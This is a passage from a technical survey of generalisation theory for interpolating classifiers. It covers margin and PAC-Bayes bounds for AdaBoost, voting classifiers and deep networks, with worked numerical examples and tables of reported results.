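The training error is a multiple of 1/n, so it must be zero once this bound is below 1/n, which happens after ln(n)/(2ρ²) rounds. For n = 10,000 and an edge of ρ = 0.1, that is 461 rounds.

The same calculation also gives a guarantee on margins. Dividing F by the sum of the α_t gives a vote f whose weights sum to one, and the margin of a training point is y f(x). Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, verifies that after ln(n)/ρ² rounds every training margin is above ρ/2. In the example, 922 rounds guarantee margins above 0.05, and longer runs guarantee margins up to almost 0.1. The weak point is the assumption that the edge stays constant. As boosting concentrates weight on hard training points,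 ε_t tends to rise, possibly to ½.

### Test error after the training error is zero

Freund and Schapire's first bound on AdaBoost's true error grew with the number of rounds, so it predicted that long runs would overfit, but experiments showed the opposite. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) boosted decision trees on a data set of letters of the alphabet. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the trees' combined vote made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the trees had more than two million nodes in total, and the test error was 3.1%.

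The training error had been zero since round five, so it could not explain this improvement, but the margins had changed. With 26 classes, an example's margin is the correct label's share of the vote minus the largest share of any wrong label. At round five, about 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and by round 100 every example was above 0.5. The curves come from single runs, but Schapire and colleagues saw similar patterns on two other data sets. They also proved that large margins limit the true error regardless of the number of rounds.

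### The vote bound as a PAC-Bayes argument

Langford, Seeger and Megiddo turned the 1998 proof into a PAC-Bayes proof in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*. A slightly simpler version works for an interpolating learner.

Let M be the number of base classifiers available, and let a_h be the share of the vote that belongs to the base classifier h. To build a Gibbs classifier from f, draw N base classifiers independently, picking h with probability a_h each time, and let the N drawn classifiers cast equal votes. Take N odd so that there are no ties. The prior makes N independent draws too, but uniformly from all M base classifiers. Since the draws are independent, the KL divergence is N times that of a single draw:

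KL(Q‖P) = N Σ_h a_h ln(a_h M) ≤ N ln M.

If a training point has margin at least γ, each drawn classifier labels it correctly with probability at least (1+γ)/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded variables strays far from its expectation. Here it implies that the sampled vote is wrong on that point with probability at most e^(−Nγ²/2). Choosing N = 2 ln(n)/γ² makes this probability at most 1/n.

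The original vote f is the majority vote of Q. If y f(x) > 0, each draw is more likely to be right than wrong, so an odd number of draws produces a correct majority more than half the time. If y f(x) < 0, the reverse holds. The true error of f is therefore at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier, and the PAC-Bayes theorem gives

e(f) ≤ constant · [ ln(n) ln(M)/γ² + ln(1/δ) ] / n.

The number of boosting rounds does not appear in the bound. The prior depends on N, so the analyst must fix N in advance or split δ over several candidate values of N, as with a list of kernels.

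Suppose there are a million base classifiers, all margins are at least 0.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small N. Using the exact binomial probability instead, N = 25 is enough to reduce the training error of the sampled vote to 0.34%. The KL divergence is at most 345 nats, so the bound is 4.7% for the Gibbs classifier and 9.3% for f. The 1998 bound is about 35% for the same values, and Schapire and colleagues called their own bounds "still very loose".

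The bound is much weaker for small margins. With margins of 0.1, no choice of N brings the bound on f below 50% at 10,000 examples. A constant edge of 0.1 cannot guarantee a margin above about 0.1, however long AdaBoost runs, so in this example the bound is useful only when the actual margins are larger than the guaranteed margin.

### Spreading the vote

Langford, Seeger and Megiddo's version improves on the 1998 bound when the vote is spread over many base classifiers. If f divides its weight equally among 1,000 of a million classifiers, each draw adds ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats to the complexity term instead of ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. If f divides its weight equally over the whole class, each draw adds zero.

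Their toy problem has 10,000 features, each of which independently agrees with the label 75% of the time, and at most 150 training examples. When examples are scarce, some features agree with every training label by luck, and AdaBoost puts all its weight on one of them. That vote has a margin of 1 on every training example, the largest possible, and a true error of 25%. The uniform vote over all features has margins near 0.5 and is almost never wrong. A bound based only on the margin and M is therefore lower for the worse classifier. The KL divergence of a single draw is 9.2 nats for the single feature and zero for the uniform vote, so the PAC-Bayes bound can rank them correctly.

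The argument is limited for infinite base classes, such as trees that compare real-valued features with arbitrary thresholds, because a vote over finitely many trees then typically has infinite KL divergence, as a single classifier does. Spreading each tree over slightly perturbed versions of itself can avoid this, provided its predictions barely change. The general bounds for infinite classes instead use the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the base classifiers can label in every possible way.

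### Why votes need their own margin

Langford and Shawe-Taylor distinguish two kinds of margin bound. One applies to kernel machines, where the weight vector and the input each have Euclidean length at most one. The other applies to votes, where the absolute weights sum to at most one and each base prediction has absolute value at most one. Their Gaussian posterior suits the Euclidean case, and sampling base classifiers suits the vote.

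To compare the two, treat the M base predictions on x as an input vector. Its entries are all ±1, so its length is √M. If ‖a‖ is the length of the weight vector, the Euclidean margin of the same vote is

y f(x) / (‖a‖ √M).

Since the weights sum to one, ‖a‖ lies between 1/√M and 1, and the Euclidean margin never exceeds the vote margin. The two are equal when the weights are uniform and differ most when a single base classifier has all the weight. If that classifier is right on every example and M is a million, the vote margin is 1 and the Euclidean margin is 0.001. The complexity term in the Gaussian construction would then scale with 1/γ² = 1,000,000, whereas the sampling construction needs a single draw, which contributes ln M ≈ 13.8 nats. The bound for the vote therefore suits problems in which only a few base classifiers are informative, but it has an extra factor of ln M when many of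 them are.

### Breiman's objection

When the margin loss is zero, the bound above depends on the training margins only through the smallest one. Breiman proved a bound of this form in 1999 and designed an algorithm, arc-gv, to exploit it. Arc-gv is AdaBoost with ½ ln((1+m)/(1−m)) subtracted from the voting weight in each round, where m is the smallest margin of the current vote. Under suitable conditions, its minimum margin converges to the largest possible value. Breiman ran both algorithms using decision trees with a fixed number of leaves. Arc-gv reached higher margins across the whole training set but did worse on test data in almost every case.

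Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, reproduced this result. They used 16-leaf trees, 500 rounds and ten random splits of each of five data sets. Each table cell gives AdaBoost's value first and arc-gv's second.

| Data set | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
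| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Their explanation is that arc-gv achieves its margins by using more complex base classifiers. Its trees have the same number of leaves as AdaBoost's but are deeper, so some of their predictions depend on long chains of conditions that few examples satisfy. The gap between a tree's test and training error was also larger for arc-gv on all five data sets. On the digits 4 and 9, for example, it was 4.1 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for AdaBoost.

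The gap is better evidence than the depth. There are about 9.7 million shapes of tree with 16 leaves, and 1.5 million of them have depth at most 7, so lifting that depth limit adds less than 2 nats to ln M. The digit images have 196 pixels with four intensity levels, which allow 588 different questions. A tree uses 15 of them, and ln M is then about 123. Lifting the depth limit therefore changes ln M by less than 2%, while arc-gv's larger minimum margin on the digits 4 and 9 lowers 1/γ² by about 15%. Taken literally, the bound is still lower for arc-gv, but it is vacuous for both algorithms because these experiments used only 1,000 training images. Breiman's experiment does not contradict the margin theorem, but at this sample size we cannot use the theorem to tell which of two votes will predict better.

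Reyzin and Schapire repeated the comparison with stumps, which all have the same complexity. After 100 rounds arc-gv usually had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had a much larger average margin on every data set (0.20 against 0.05 on the digits 4 and 9) and a lower test error on four of the five. They note that the 1998 bound uses the whole distribution of margins, so it need not be lower for arc-gv here. This argument does not help with interpolating learners, however, because the average minimum margin was negative for both algorithms on three of the five data sets, so these votes still made training errors. Reyzin and Schapire knew of no base class of fixed complexity for which arc-gv's margins were higher overall, and such a class would be the cleanest test of the theory.

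### How tight the bounds have become

The 1998 bound keeps its square-root form even when every training margin is above γ, so that the margin loss is zero. Breiman's bound removed the square root in that case. In 2013, Gao and Zhou connected the two with a bound that also allows some small margins and reduces to Breiman's when the margin loss is zero.

Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, proved the first margin-based lower bounds on error. They put most of the probability on one input and spread the rest over about ln(M)/γ² others with random labels. The base class is rich enough to give some vote a margin of γ on the whole sample. A sample of n examples misses many of the rare inputs, and a learner can only guess their labels. For every learner, there is therefore a distribution on which its true error is at least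 a constant times ln(M)/(γ²n). A variant of the construction produces a vote that has margin γ on the whole sample but an error larger by a factor of ln n, which matches Breiman's bound.

The remaining gaps have closed since 2025. In *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) extended the random rounding they had used for half-spaces and found the exact rate, up to constants, for finite base classes at every level of margin loss. For infinite base classes, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025) almost removed the extra logarithms in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, and Høgsgaard removed the rest for zero margin loss in July 2026. The table gives each rate at zero margin loss, up to constants and a separate term for δ.

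| Result | Base class | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | M classifiers | √( ln n · ln M / (γ²n) ) |
| Breiman, 1999 | M classifiers | ln n · ln M / (γ²n) |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | M classifiers | ln(γ²n/ln M) · ln M / (γ²n) |
| Gao and Zhou, 2013 | VC dimension d | d · ln(n/d) · ln n / (γ²n) |
| Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025 | VC dimension d | d · L · (ln L)² / (γ²n), with L = ln(γ²n/d) |
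| Høgsgaard, 2026 | VC dimension d | d · ln(γ²n/d) / (γ²n) |

For d = 10, γ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the factor d/(γ²n) is 0.01. The logarithms multiply it by about 106 in the 2013 bound, by 10.7 in the bound of Høgsgaard and Larsen, and by 4.6 in Høgsgaard's bound.

For finite base classes, the PAC-Bayes argument achieves the best rate at zero margin loss. Choosing N = 2 ln(γ²n/ln M)/γ² instead of 2 ln(n)/γ² makes the training error of the sampled vote at most ln M/(γ²n), and the KL term then has the same order as Larsen and Schalburg's bound. Their bound improves on the PAC-Bayes one mainly for votes with some margin loss. The newer theorems have unspecified constants, so a numerical guarantee still needs the PAC-Bayes version, as it does for kernel machines.

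Høgsgaard's proof resembles Hanneke and Kontorovich's proof for support vector machines. It adds a small second sample and bounds the probability that some vote has margin above γ on all the training points yet misclassifies the entire second sample. For a fixed pool of points, the subsets that could be the second sample when this happens form a family of VC dimension at most a constant times d/γ². There are few such subsets compared with all the ways of choosing the second sample from the pool, so the event is rare. Høgsgaard credits the idea to exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5.

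Since AdaBoost reaches margins above ρ/2, its true error after ln(n)/ρ² rounds is at most a constant times

d ln(ρ²n/d)/(ρ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n.

Earlier work had constructed distributions and base learners for which AdaBoost's error is at least this large, so the rate is tight. AdaBoost's error can therefore include the logarithmic factor, unlike that of the maximum-margin kernel machine. Other boosting algorithms avoid this factor. Høgsgaard and Larsen show that a majority vote of three AdaBoost classifiers trained on separate samples has expected error of order d/(ρ²n), which is the best that any boosting algorithm can guarantee.

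### Fitting noisy points locally

The results for AdaBoost assume that the base learner keeps its edge on every reweighting of the sample. A rich enough base class can keep that edge even when some labels are wrong, and AdaBoost will then fit the wrong labels too. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) argues that fitting them does little harm, for a reason unrelated to margins. A deep tree can isolate a mislabelled point in a small region. Averaging many such trees shrinks that region further, because the trees carve out different strips around the point and outvote one another away from it. The paper calls the resulting classifier "spiked-smooth".

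In their simplest simulations, the label does not depend on the input. It is +1 for 80% of the training points and −1 for the rest, so the best rule always predicts +1. With 400 points spread over a square, the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, matched the best rule on 79% of the square. AdaBoost with trees of depth 8 matched it on 87%, and a random forest, an equal vote of trees grown on random resamples of the data, on 94%. With 5,000 points in 20 dimensions, the share of fresh inputs on which AdaBoost differed from the best rule fell from 14% after nine rounds to 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000.

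The base classifiers must be able to isolate a single point. A stump splits the whole input space along one feature, so a vote of stumps cannot fit one noisy example without changing its predictions far away. Wyner and colleagues therefore recommend large trees and many rounds, although larger trees raise d in every margin bound. Their account is a conjecture supported by simulations, with no bound on the true error. It also relies on the favourable setting of pure noise in 20 dimensions, where each noisy point is far from almost every new input.

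*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) reports a less favourable test of boosting. The label depends on one feature with eight values, 16 binary features are irrelevant, and the best possible classifier errs 15% of the time. Gradient boosting, a relative of AdaBoost, and a random forest both fitted practically every label in a training set of 4,096 examples. Boosting's error was 6.4 percentage points above the minimum, compared with 0.5 points for the forest and 13.1 points for a single full-depth tree. Averaging many trees therefore does not by itself guarantee that the effect of noisy labels stays local.

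For votes that maximise the minimum margin, there are exact results in one idealised model. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifiers*, take d independent normal features in place of the base predictions and let the clean label depend on only a few of them. The classifier separates the training data with the largest margin for weights whose absolute values sum to one. When noise flips a constant fraction of the labels, its error against the clean labels is close to

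√( κ / ln(d/n) ),

where κ depends only on the noise. The error does go to zero if d grows fast enough compared with n, but extremely slowly. If d = n², raising n from 10,000 to 100 million reduces it by only about 29%. Methods that do not fit the noisy labels reach errors of order s ln(d)/√n when s features matter.

Maximising the margin is not ideal in this model even when every label is correct. The maximum-margin classifier's error then falls roughly like n^(−1/3), while the best methods achieve about s ln(d)/n. The true rule has a small margin because some training inputs lie close to its boundary, and the maximum-margin classifier gets a larger margin by tilting away from the true rule.

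The slow rate under noise comes from measuring the weight vector by the sum of its absolute weights. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (2022) covers the same kind of data but measures the weight vector by the ℓp norm, (Σ|w_i|^p)^(1/p), for p strictly between 1 and 2. These maximum-margin classifiers also fit every flipped label, but their error falls at nearly the best possible rate. AdaBoost corresponds to p = 1. The general consistency result for AdaBoost, restated in *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-$\ell_1$-Norm Interpolated Classifiers* (2020), requires stopping at a suitable round, in which case the error approaches the Bayes risk as the sample grows.

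## The case for margin guarantees: deep networks

A deep network passes its input through several layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, and a rectifier φ then replaces every negative entry with zero. With L weight matrices, the output is

f_w(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} ⋯ φ(W_1 x)).

The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin on a training point is the correct class's score minus the highest other score.

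Langford and Shawe-Taylor's argument for linear classifiers uses two properties that deep networks lack. In a linear classifier, noise u in the weights changes the score on x by ⟨u, x⟩, which does not depend on the learned weights. In a two-layer network, noise in W_1 is multiplied by W_2 before it reaches the output, so its effect depends on what the network has learned. By symmetry, a linear classifier also makes the same predictions as the majority vote of its noisy copies. Networks lack this symmetry, so part of the margin is needed to show that the network and its noisy copies agree.

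The scale of the weights is another complication. Multiplying W_1 by 10 and dividing W_2 by 10 leaves every output and margin unchanged, but noise of a fixed size is now ten times as large relative to W_2. A sensible bound should not depend on this rescaling or on the overall scale of the weights.

### A bound from spectral norms

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, solved both problems with Gaussian noise and two matrix norms. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Inputs have length at most r, and no layer has more than h units.

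The proof first multiplies each W_i by β/‖W_i‖₂, where β is the geometric mean of the L spectral norms. These factors multiply to one, so the function stays the same. Every layer now has spectral norm β, so the proof can use noise with the same standard deviation σ for all of them.

Next comes a bound on how far noise can move the output. Let U_i be the noise in layer i, with ‖U_i‖₂ ≤ ‖W_i‖₂/L. The change that has built up before layer i grows by a factor of at most ‖W_i‖₂ + ‖U_i‖₂, and the layer adds a new change of at most ‖U_i‖₂ times the length of its input. The rectifier never increases a distance. Since (1 + 1/L)^L is at most e, combining these steps over all layers gives

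|f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x)| ≤ e r (∏ ‖W_i‖₂) Σ ‖U_i‖₂/‖W_i‖₂.

With probability at least 1/2, Gaussian noise has spectral norm at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)) in every layer at once. Neyshabur and colleagues want the output to change by less than γ/4, so they choose

σ = γ / ( 42 L r β^{L−1} √(h ln(4Lh)) ).

The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ, and the posterior is the same Gaussian centred at the learned weights w, so their KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Because β is known only after training, the proof fixes a grid of possible values in advance and splits δ among them.

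The last step removes the randomness. Condition the posterior on the noise that moves every score by less than γ/4 on every input. This event has probability at least 1/2, so conditioning at most doubles the KL divergence, apart from a small constant. A margin is a difference of two scores and therefore moves by less than γ/2. If the original network errs on a fresh input, every remaining noisy copy has a margin below γ/2 there. If a noisy copy has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training point, the original margin there is below γ. Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to the noisy copies, with the margin loss at level γ/2, gives a bound on the original network. Up to constants, its true error exceeds its margin loss at level γ by at most

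√( [ r² L² h ln(Lh) · ∏‖W_i‖₂² · Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂² + ln(Ln/δ) ] / (γ²n) ).

The bound depends on the margin through γ/(r∏‖W_i‖₂), which neither kind of rescaling changes. With a single layer, this ratio is the normalised margin of a linear classifier.

Because of the square root, the bound does not give an interpolating learner the 1/n rate, even when every training margin is above γ. For example, suppose a network has three weight matrices and 600 units per layer. In the most optimistic case that Neyshabur and colleagues consider, r²∏‖W_i‖₂²/γ² equals 1. Each ratio ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂² is at least 1 for any matrix, so with the constants from the proof, the KL divergence is at least 127 million nats. The bound then drops below 50% only at about 8 billion examples.

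The bound does not have to lose the fast rate. If every training margin is above γ, then after conditioning, every noisy copy has training margins above γ/2, so its margin loss at level γ/2 is zero. The binary KL form of the PAC-Bayes theorem would then restore the 1/n rate, and the example would need about 370 million training points instead of 8 billion. Most of the looseness comes from the KL divergence.

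Even in the optimistic case, the norm-based bound is rarely lower than one based on counting parameters. The VC dimension of these networks is of order L²h², up to logarithms. For the norm-based bound to be lower, ‖W_i‖_F² must be well below (h/L)‖W_i‖₂². A freshly initialised square matrix usually has a spectral norm near 2 and a Frobenius norm near √h, so the ratio of their squares is about h/4. Networks with four or more layers therefore fail the condition unless training concentrates the weights in a few directions. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had also proved a bound with the same product of spectral norms, using a longer covering-number argument. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised version of that bound is strictly better than theirs, so the main advantage of the PAC-Bayes proof is its simplicity.

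### Stability on typical inputs

The factor h arises because the noise must be harmless on all inputs at once. In a linear classifier in N dimensions, for example, Gaussian noise moves the score of one fixed input of length r by about σr, but it always moves the score of some input of that length by about σr√N.

Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, give a general recipe with a weaker requirement. For a deployed classifier f, find a distribution Q of random stand-ins such that, on each input separately, the margin of a random stand-in differs from that of f by more than γ/2 with probability at most ε. Let κ be the smallest KL divergence from the prior that any such distribution can have. If every training margin is at least γ, then

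e(f) ≤ [ κ + ln(1/δ) ] / n + 4ε ln(1/ε).

With ε = 1/n, this keeps the fast rate up to a logarithm. The value of ε must be positive, because for linear classifiers with ε = 0, every prior provably has some classifier for which κ grows in proportion to the dimension.

For linear classifiers with inputs of length at most 1, the recipe rescales w to length θ/γ and adds standard normal noise to each weight. The KL divergence is then θ²/(2γ²), and ε is at most e^(−θ²/8). Setting θ² = 8 ln n gives a bound of (8 ln n/γ² + ln(1/δ))/n. At γ = 0.25, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 12%, compared with 1.8% from Langford and Shawe-Taylor's approximation. The general recipe is looser, but it has a short proof and explicit constants.

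Applying the recipe to a deep network still requires finding stand-ins whose scores stay close to the originals. Biggs and Guedj again use Gaussian noise and the product of spectral norms. Their bound replaces a factor of L with √(ln n) and measures each matrix's distance from a prior matrix that the analyst chooses, such as its random initialisation. The bound has the same square root as before, and they write that it "shares the same shortcomings".

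They avoid the product for one special architecture, a network with a single hidden layer whose units compute the error function erf, an S-shaped curve. Such a unit is exactly the average of sign(⟨v, x⟩) over Gaussian weights v, so random sign units make natural stand-ins. For a layer of K units with weights U and output weights V, the bound on the excess error is, up to logarithms,

√K ( V_max ‖U − U⁰‖_F + ‖V‖_F ) / (γ√n),

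where U⁰ is the prior matrix and V_max the largest output weight. In their experiments this quantity followed the gap between test and training error when the sample size changed, and to some extent when the learning rate changed, but not when the width changed. Another option is to remove only part of the randomness. If the lower layers stay random and only the top layers are fixed, the KL divergence is a sum of one term for each part.

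Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, removed the product of spectral norms from the bound for ordinary rectifier networks. The product describes a worst case in which each layer stretches its input along the direction that the next layer stretches most, which seldom happens in a trained network. They measure on the training data how strongly each layer's output responds to changes in earlier layers. They also require that no pre-activation, the input to a rectifier, be close to zero. Small noise then never switches a unit on or off, so the network acts on the noise as a linear map would.

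These properties must also hold on fresh inputs, and a proof cannot simply assume that. Nagarajan and Kolter establish them one layer at a time. If the conditions for the lower layers hold on most fresh inputs, then noise barely affects the next layer there, and a further use of the PAC-Bayes theorem extends that layer's condition from the training set to fresh inputs. The excess error is then at most, up to logarithms,

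L ‖w − z‖ / (σ* √n),

where z is the random initialisation and σ* is the largest noise level that the conditions tolerate.

They computed the terms of this bound for networks with 40 units per layer trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The bound grew with depth L as 1.57^L, while earlier bounds containing a product of spectral norms grew as 2.15^L. At 28 layers, 2.15^L is about 6,600 times 1.57^L. For shallower networks, the new bound was orders of magnitude larger than the earlier ones, because 1/σ* grows with the inverse of the smallest pre-activation. A network with 1,000 hidden units and 10,000 training images has ten million pre-activations, and the smallest will be very close to zero. Leaving out the 5% of training images with the smallest values reduced this term by orders of magnitude, but the theorem does not allow such exceptions. In the same year, they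 also proved that uniform convergence, a guarantee for a whole set of classifiers at once, fails for some trained networks.

### What random labels require of a bound

In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on image data sets whose labels they had replaced with random ones. Stochastic gradient descent still reached nearly zero training error, as it did on the true labels, and computing time increased by only a small factor, according to Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017).

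With two classes and random labels, every classifier has a true error of 50%, so a valid bound must be at least 50% for nearly every training set. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training error is also vacuous for the true labels, because all three are the same. A useful bound must include some quantity that is larger after training on random labels, such as the KL divergence or the inverse of the normalised margin.

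Margins appeared to distinguish networks that had learned true labels from those that had learned random ones. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky observed that, after division by a product of spectral norms and a correction factor, margins were smaller for the networks that had learned random labels.

### Networks trained to a chosen margin

The observation is a correlation, because ordinary training does not control the normalised margin. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) controlled it. They scaled all inputs to the same length, reset the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, and used the squared loss to train the network to output the label multiplied by a target α. A network that reaches zero loss then has fixed weight norms and a margin of exactly α on every training point.

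Farhang and colleagues first repeated the earlier comparison on 1,000 MNIST digits in ten classes. One network learned the true labels and reached 81% test accuracy. Another learned random labels and stayed near 10%. When they did not control the weights, the spectrally normalised margins were larger for the true labels, as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had found. When they fixed the weight norms and set a target of 100 for the random labels and 1 for the true ones, the margins were larger for the random labels.

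The spectral bound is still a valid upper bound, but the reversal shows that it is vacuous here. On random labels in ten classes, a valid bound must be about 90% or more, and the reversed margins make the bound for the accurate network even higher.

In a second experiment, two networks with the same architecture learned the same 500 correctly labelled digits with the same target margin. One of them also had to fit 1,000 further digits with random labels. The two networks had similar distributions of normalised margins on the 500 shared digits, but test accuracy was 81% for the network trained only on correct labels and 35% for the other. A bound that depends only on those margins and the weight norms, and that holds for all weight settings at once, takes about the same value for both networks. That value must be at least about 65%, the error of the worse network, while the better network's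 error is 19%.

Farhang and colleagues found that in ordinary training, test accuracy rose with the normalised margin, the target margin divided by the product of the Frobenius norms of the weights. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled digits in three experiments, which varied the scale of the initial weights, the target margin, and the target margin with weight norms fixed. The curves of test accuracy against normalised margin nearly coincided in all three.

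To explain both findings, they use the limit of infinitely wide layers, in which a network with random Gaussian weights becomes a Gaussian process. Let Σ be its covariance function for weights of unit scale, and let σ be the actual scale. Conditioned on an exact fit of the labels multiplied by γ, the output at a new input x is normal with

mean γ Σ_xX Σ_XX⁻¹ Y and variance σ^{2L} ( Σ_xx − Σ_xX Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_Xx ).

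The mean is γ times the minimum-norm interpolant of the kernel Σ. Increasing the normalised margin γ/σ^L reduces the noise relative to the mean. Typical large-margin networks therefore predict like the interpolant, although atypical ones with the same margin can predict poorly away from the training data.

The model also implies that averaging many networks with small margins should help as much as raising the margin of one, since averaging also reduces the variance. Farhang and colleagues confirmed this by classifying digits as even or odd. The margin thus seems to predict test error among networks that training on clean labels would typically produce. A guarantee for those networks has to weight them by their prior probability, which is also the idea behind bounds for wide networks that count all consistent classifiers.

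### Numerical bounds for randomised networks

The spectral-norm argument uses a worst-case estimate of the effect of noise, whereas Dziugaite and Roy measure the effect. They divided 55,000 MNIST training images into two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and trained a network on them to nearly zero error by stochastic gradient descent. They then added independent Gaussian noise to each weight, with a separate variance for each, and adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred at the network's random initialisation.

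The training error of a random network has no closed form, so it was estimated from 150,000 sampled networks, with an allowance added for sampling error. The bounds hold with probability 96.5%.

| Hidden layers and labels | Training error, original network | Training error, randomised | Test error, randomised | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600, true | 0.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
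| 2 × 600, true | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200, true | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 1 × 600, random | 0.7% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The bounds are about five times the test error, but they pass the random-label test. For the network with 600 hidden units, the KL divergence is 39 times larger for random labels than for true ones. The network with two hidden layers of 600 units has three weight matrices, as does the example used above for the spectral-norm bound. Its KL divergence is 6,534 nats, about 19,000 times smaller than the 127 million nats in that bound's optimistic case.

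These bounds use no margin. They require only that noise in the weights seldom changes a training prediction, which can be checked by sampling. They also do not certify an interpolating learner. The randomised network misclassifies 2.8% of the training set, because larger noise reduces the KL divergence enough to outweigh the errors. For the smallest network, zero training error at the same KL divergence would lower the bound from 16% to 9%. The majority vote of the randomised network has a bound of 32%, and the original deterministic network has no bound.

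At these values, it matters how one solves the binary KL inequality. For the smallest network, simplifying it with Pinsker's inequality would give 25% instead of 16%. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) tighten the explicit bound ê(Q) + √(2 ê(Q) B) + 2B, where B is the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes theorem, by replacing 2B with B. This gives 19% here. They also show how to compute the gradient of the exact bound, which has no explicit formula, so that training can minimise the bound itself.

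With these methods they report the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their priors do not depend on the data. They set aside the tighter bounds that come from priors trained on part of the data, arguing that on CIFAR-10 this approach amounts to a test on held-out examples, because the posterior barely moves from the trained prior. García-Pérez and colleagues themselves consider the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks still much weaker than estimates from a separate test set.

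### Sensitivity, transformers and flat minima

Noise need not have the same size in every weight for a margin bound either. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, keep the requirement that noise move the scores by less than γ/4, but choose the covariance of the noise to minimise the KL divergence. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose that noise with variance σ_j² in weight j adds s_j²σ_j² to the variance of the output, and that the total must stay below a fixed limit. If the prior variance is λ, the best choice is

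σ_j² = 1 / ( 1/λ + μ s_j² ),

where μ depends on the limit. Weights that hardly affect the output keep nearly the full prior variance. In the general framework, a matrix of sensitivities takes the place of the numbers s_j, and its structure can reflect the architecture, for example the shared weights of a convolutional network. Yi and colleagues recover several earlier bounds as special cases and derive tighter ones. They build on the same square-root lemma as Neyshabur and colleagues, however, and a tighter bound of this kind can still be vacuous.

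Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, bound the squared loss and use no margin. They study a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with two attention layers, which combine information from different positions of the input. It learns functions of T bits that are sums of ω terms, where each term checks whether a particular set of D bits contains an even number of ones. They construct explicit weights that compute such a function, and bound the norm and sharpness of those weights. Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises when one adds small noise to the weights.

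The theorem assumes that the trained network fits the data exactly and has neither a larger norm nor a larger sharpness than the explicit construction. Training does not guarantee this, even if the learner penalises both quantities, because it could lower one by raising the other. In the experiments, trained networks had a norm and a sharpness about a hundred times smaller than the construction's.

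The bound applies to the trained network with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to its weights. Its first term is σ² times the sharpness, which is of order ωD³, and its second term shrinks like 1/(σ√n). Even with the best σ, the sum falls only like n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples, although the network fits its training data exactly. For ten terms of two bits each and T = 20, the bound is non-vacuous at 8,192 examples if one estimates part of the sharpness numerically. The fully analytic version needs about 2 billion examples, nearly 2,000 times the number of distinct 20-bit inputs.

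Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, obtain a faster rate by a route outside PAC-Bayes. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which favours flat regions of the loss. Sun and Lin use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the learned weights change when one training example changes. After T steps, the expected gap between true and training loss is at most a constant times

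g²/n + 1/T,

where g is the distance from the initial weights to weights with training loss at most 1/T.

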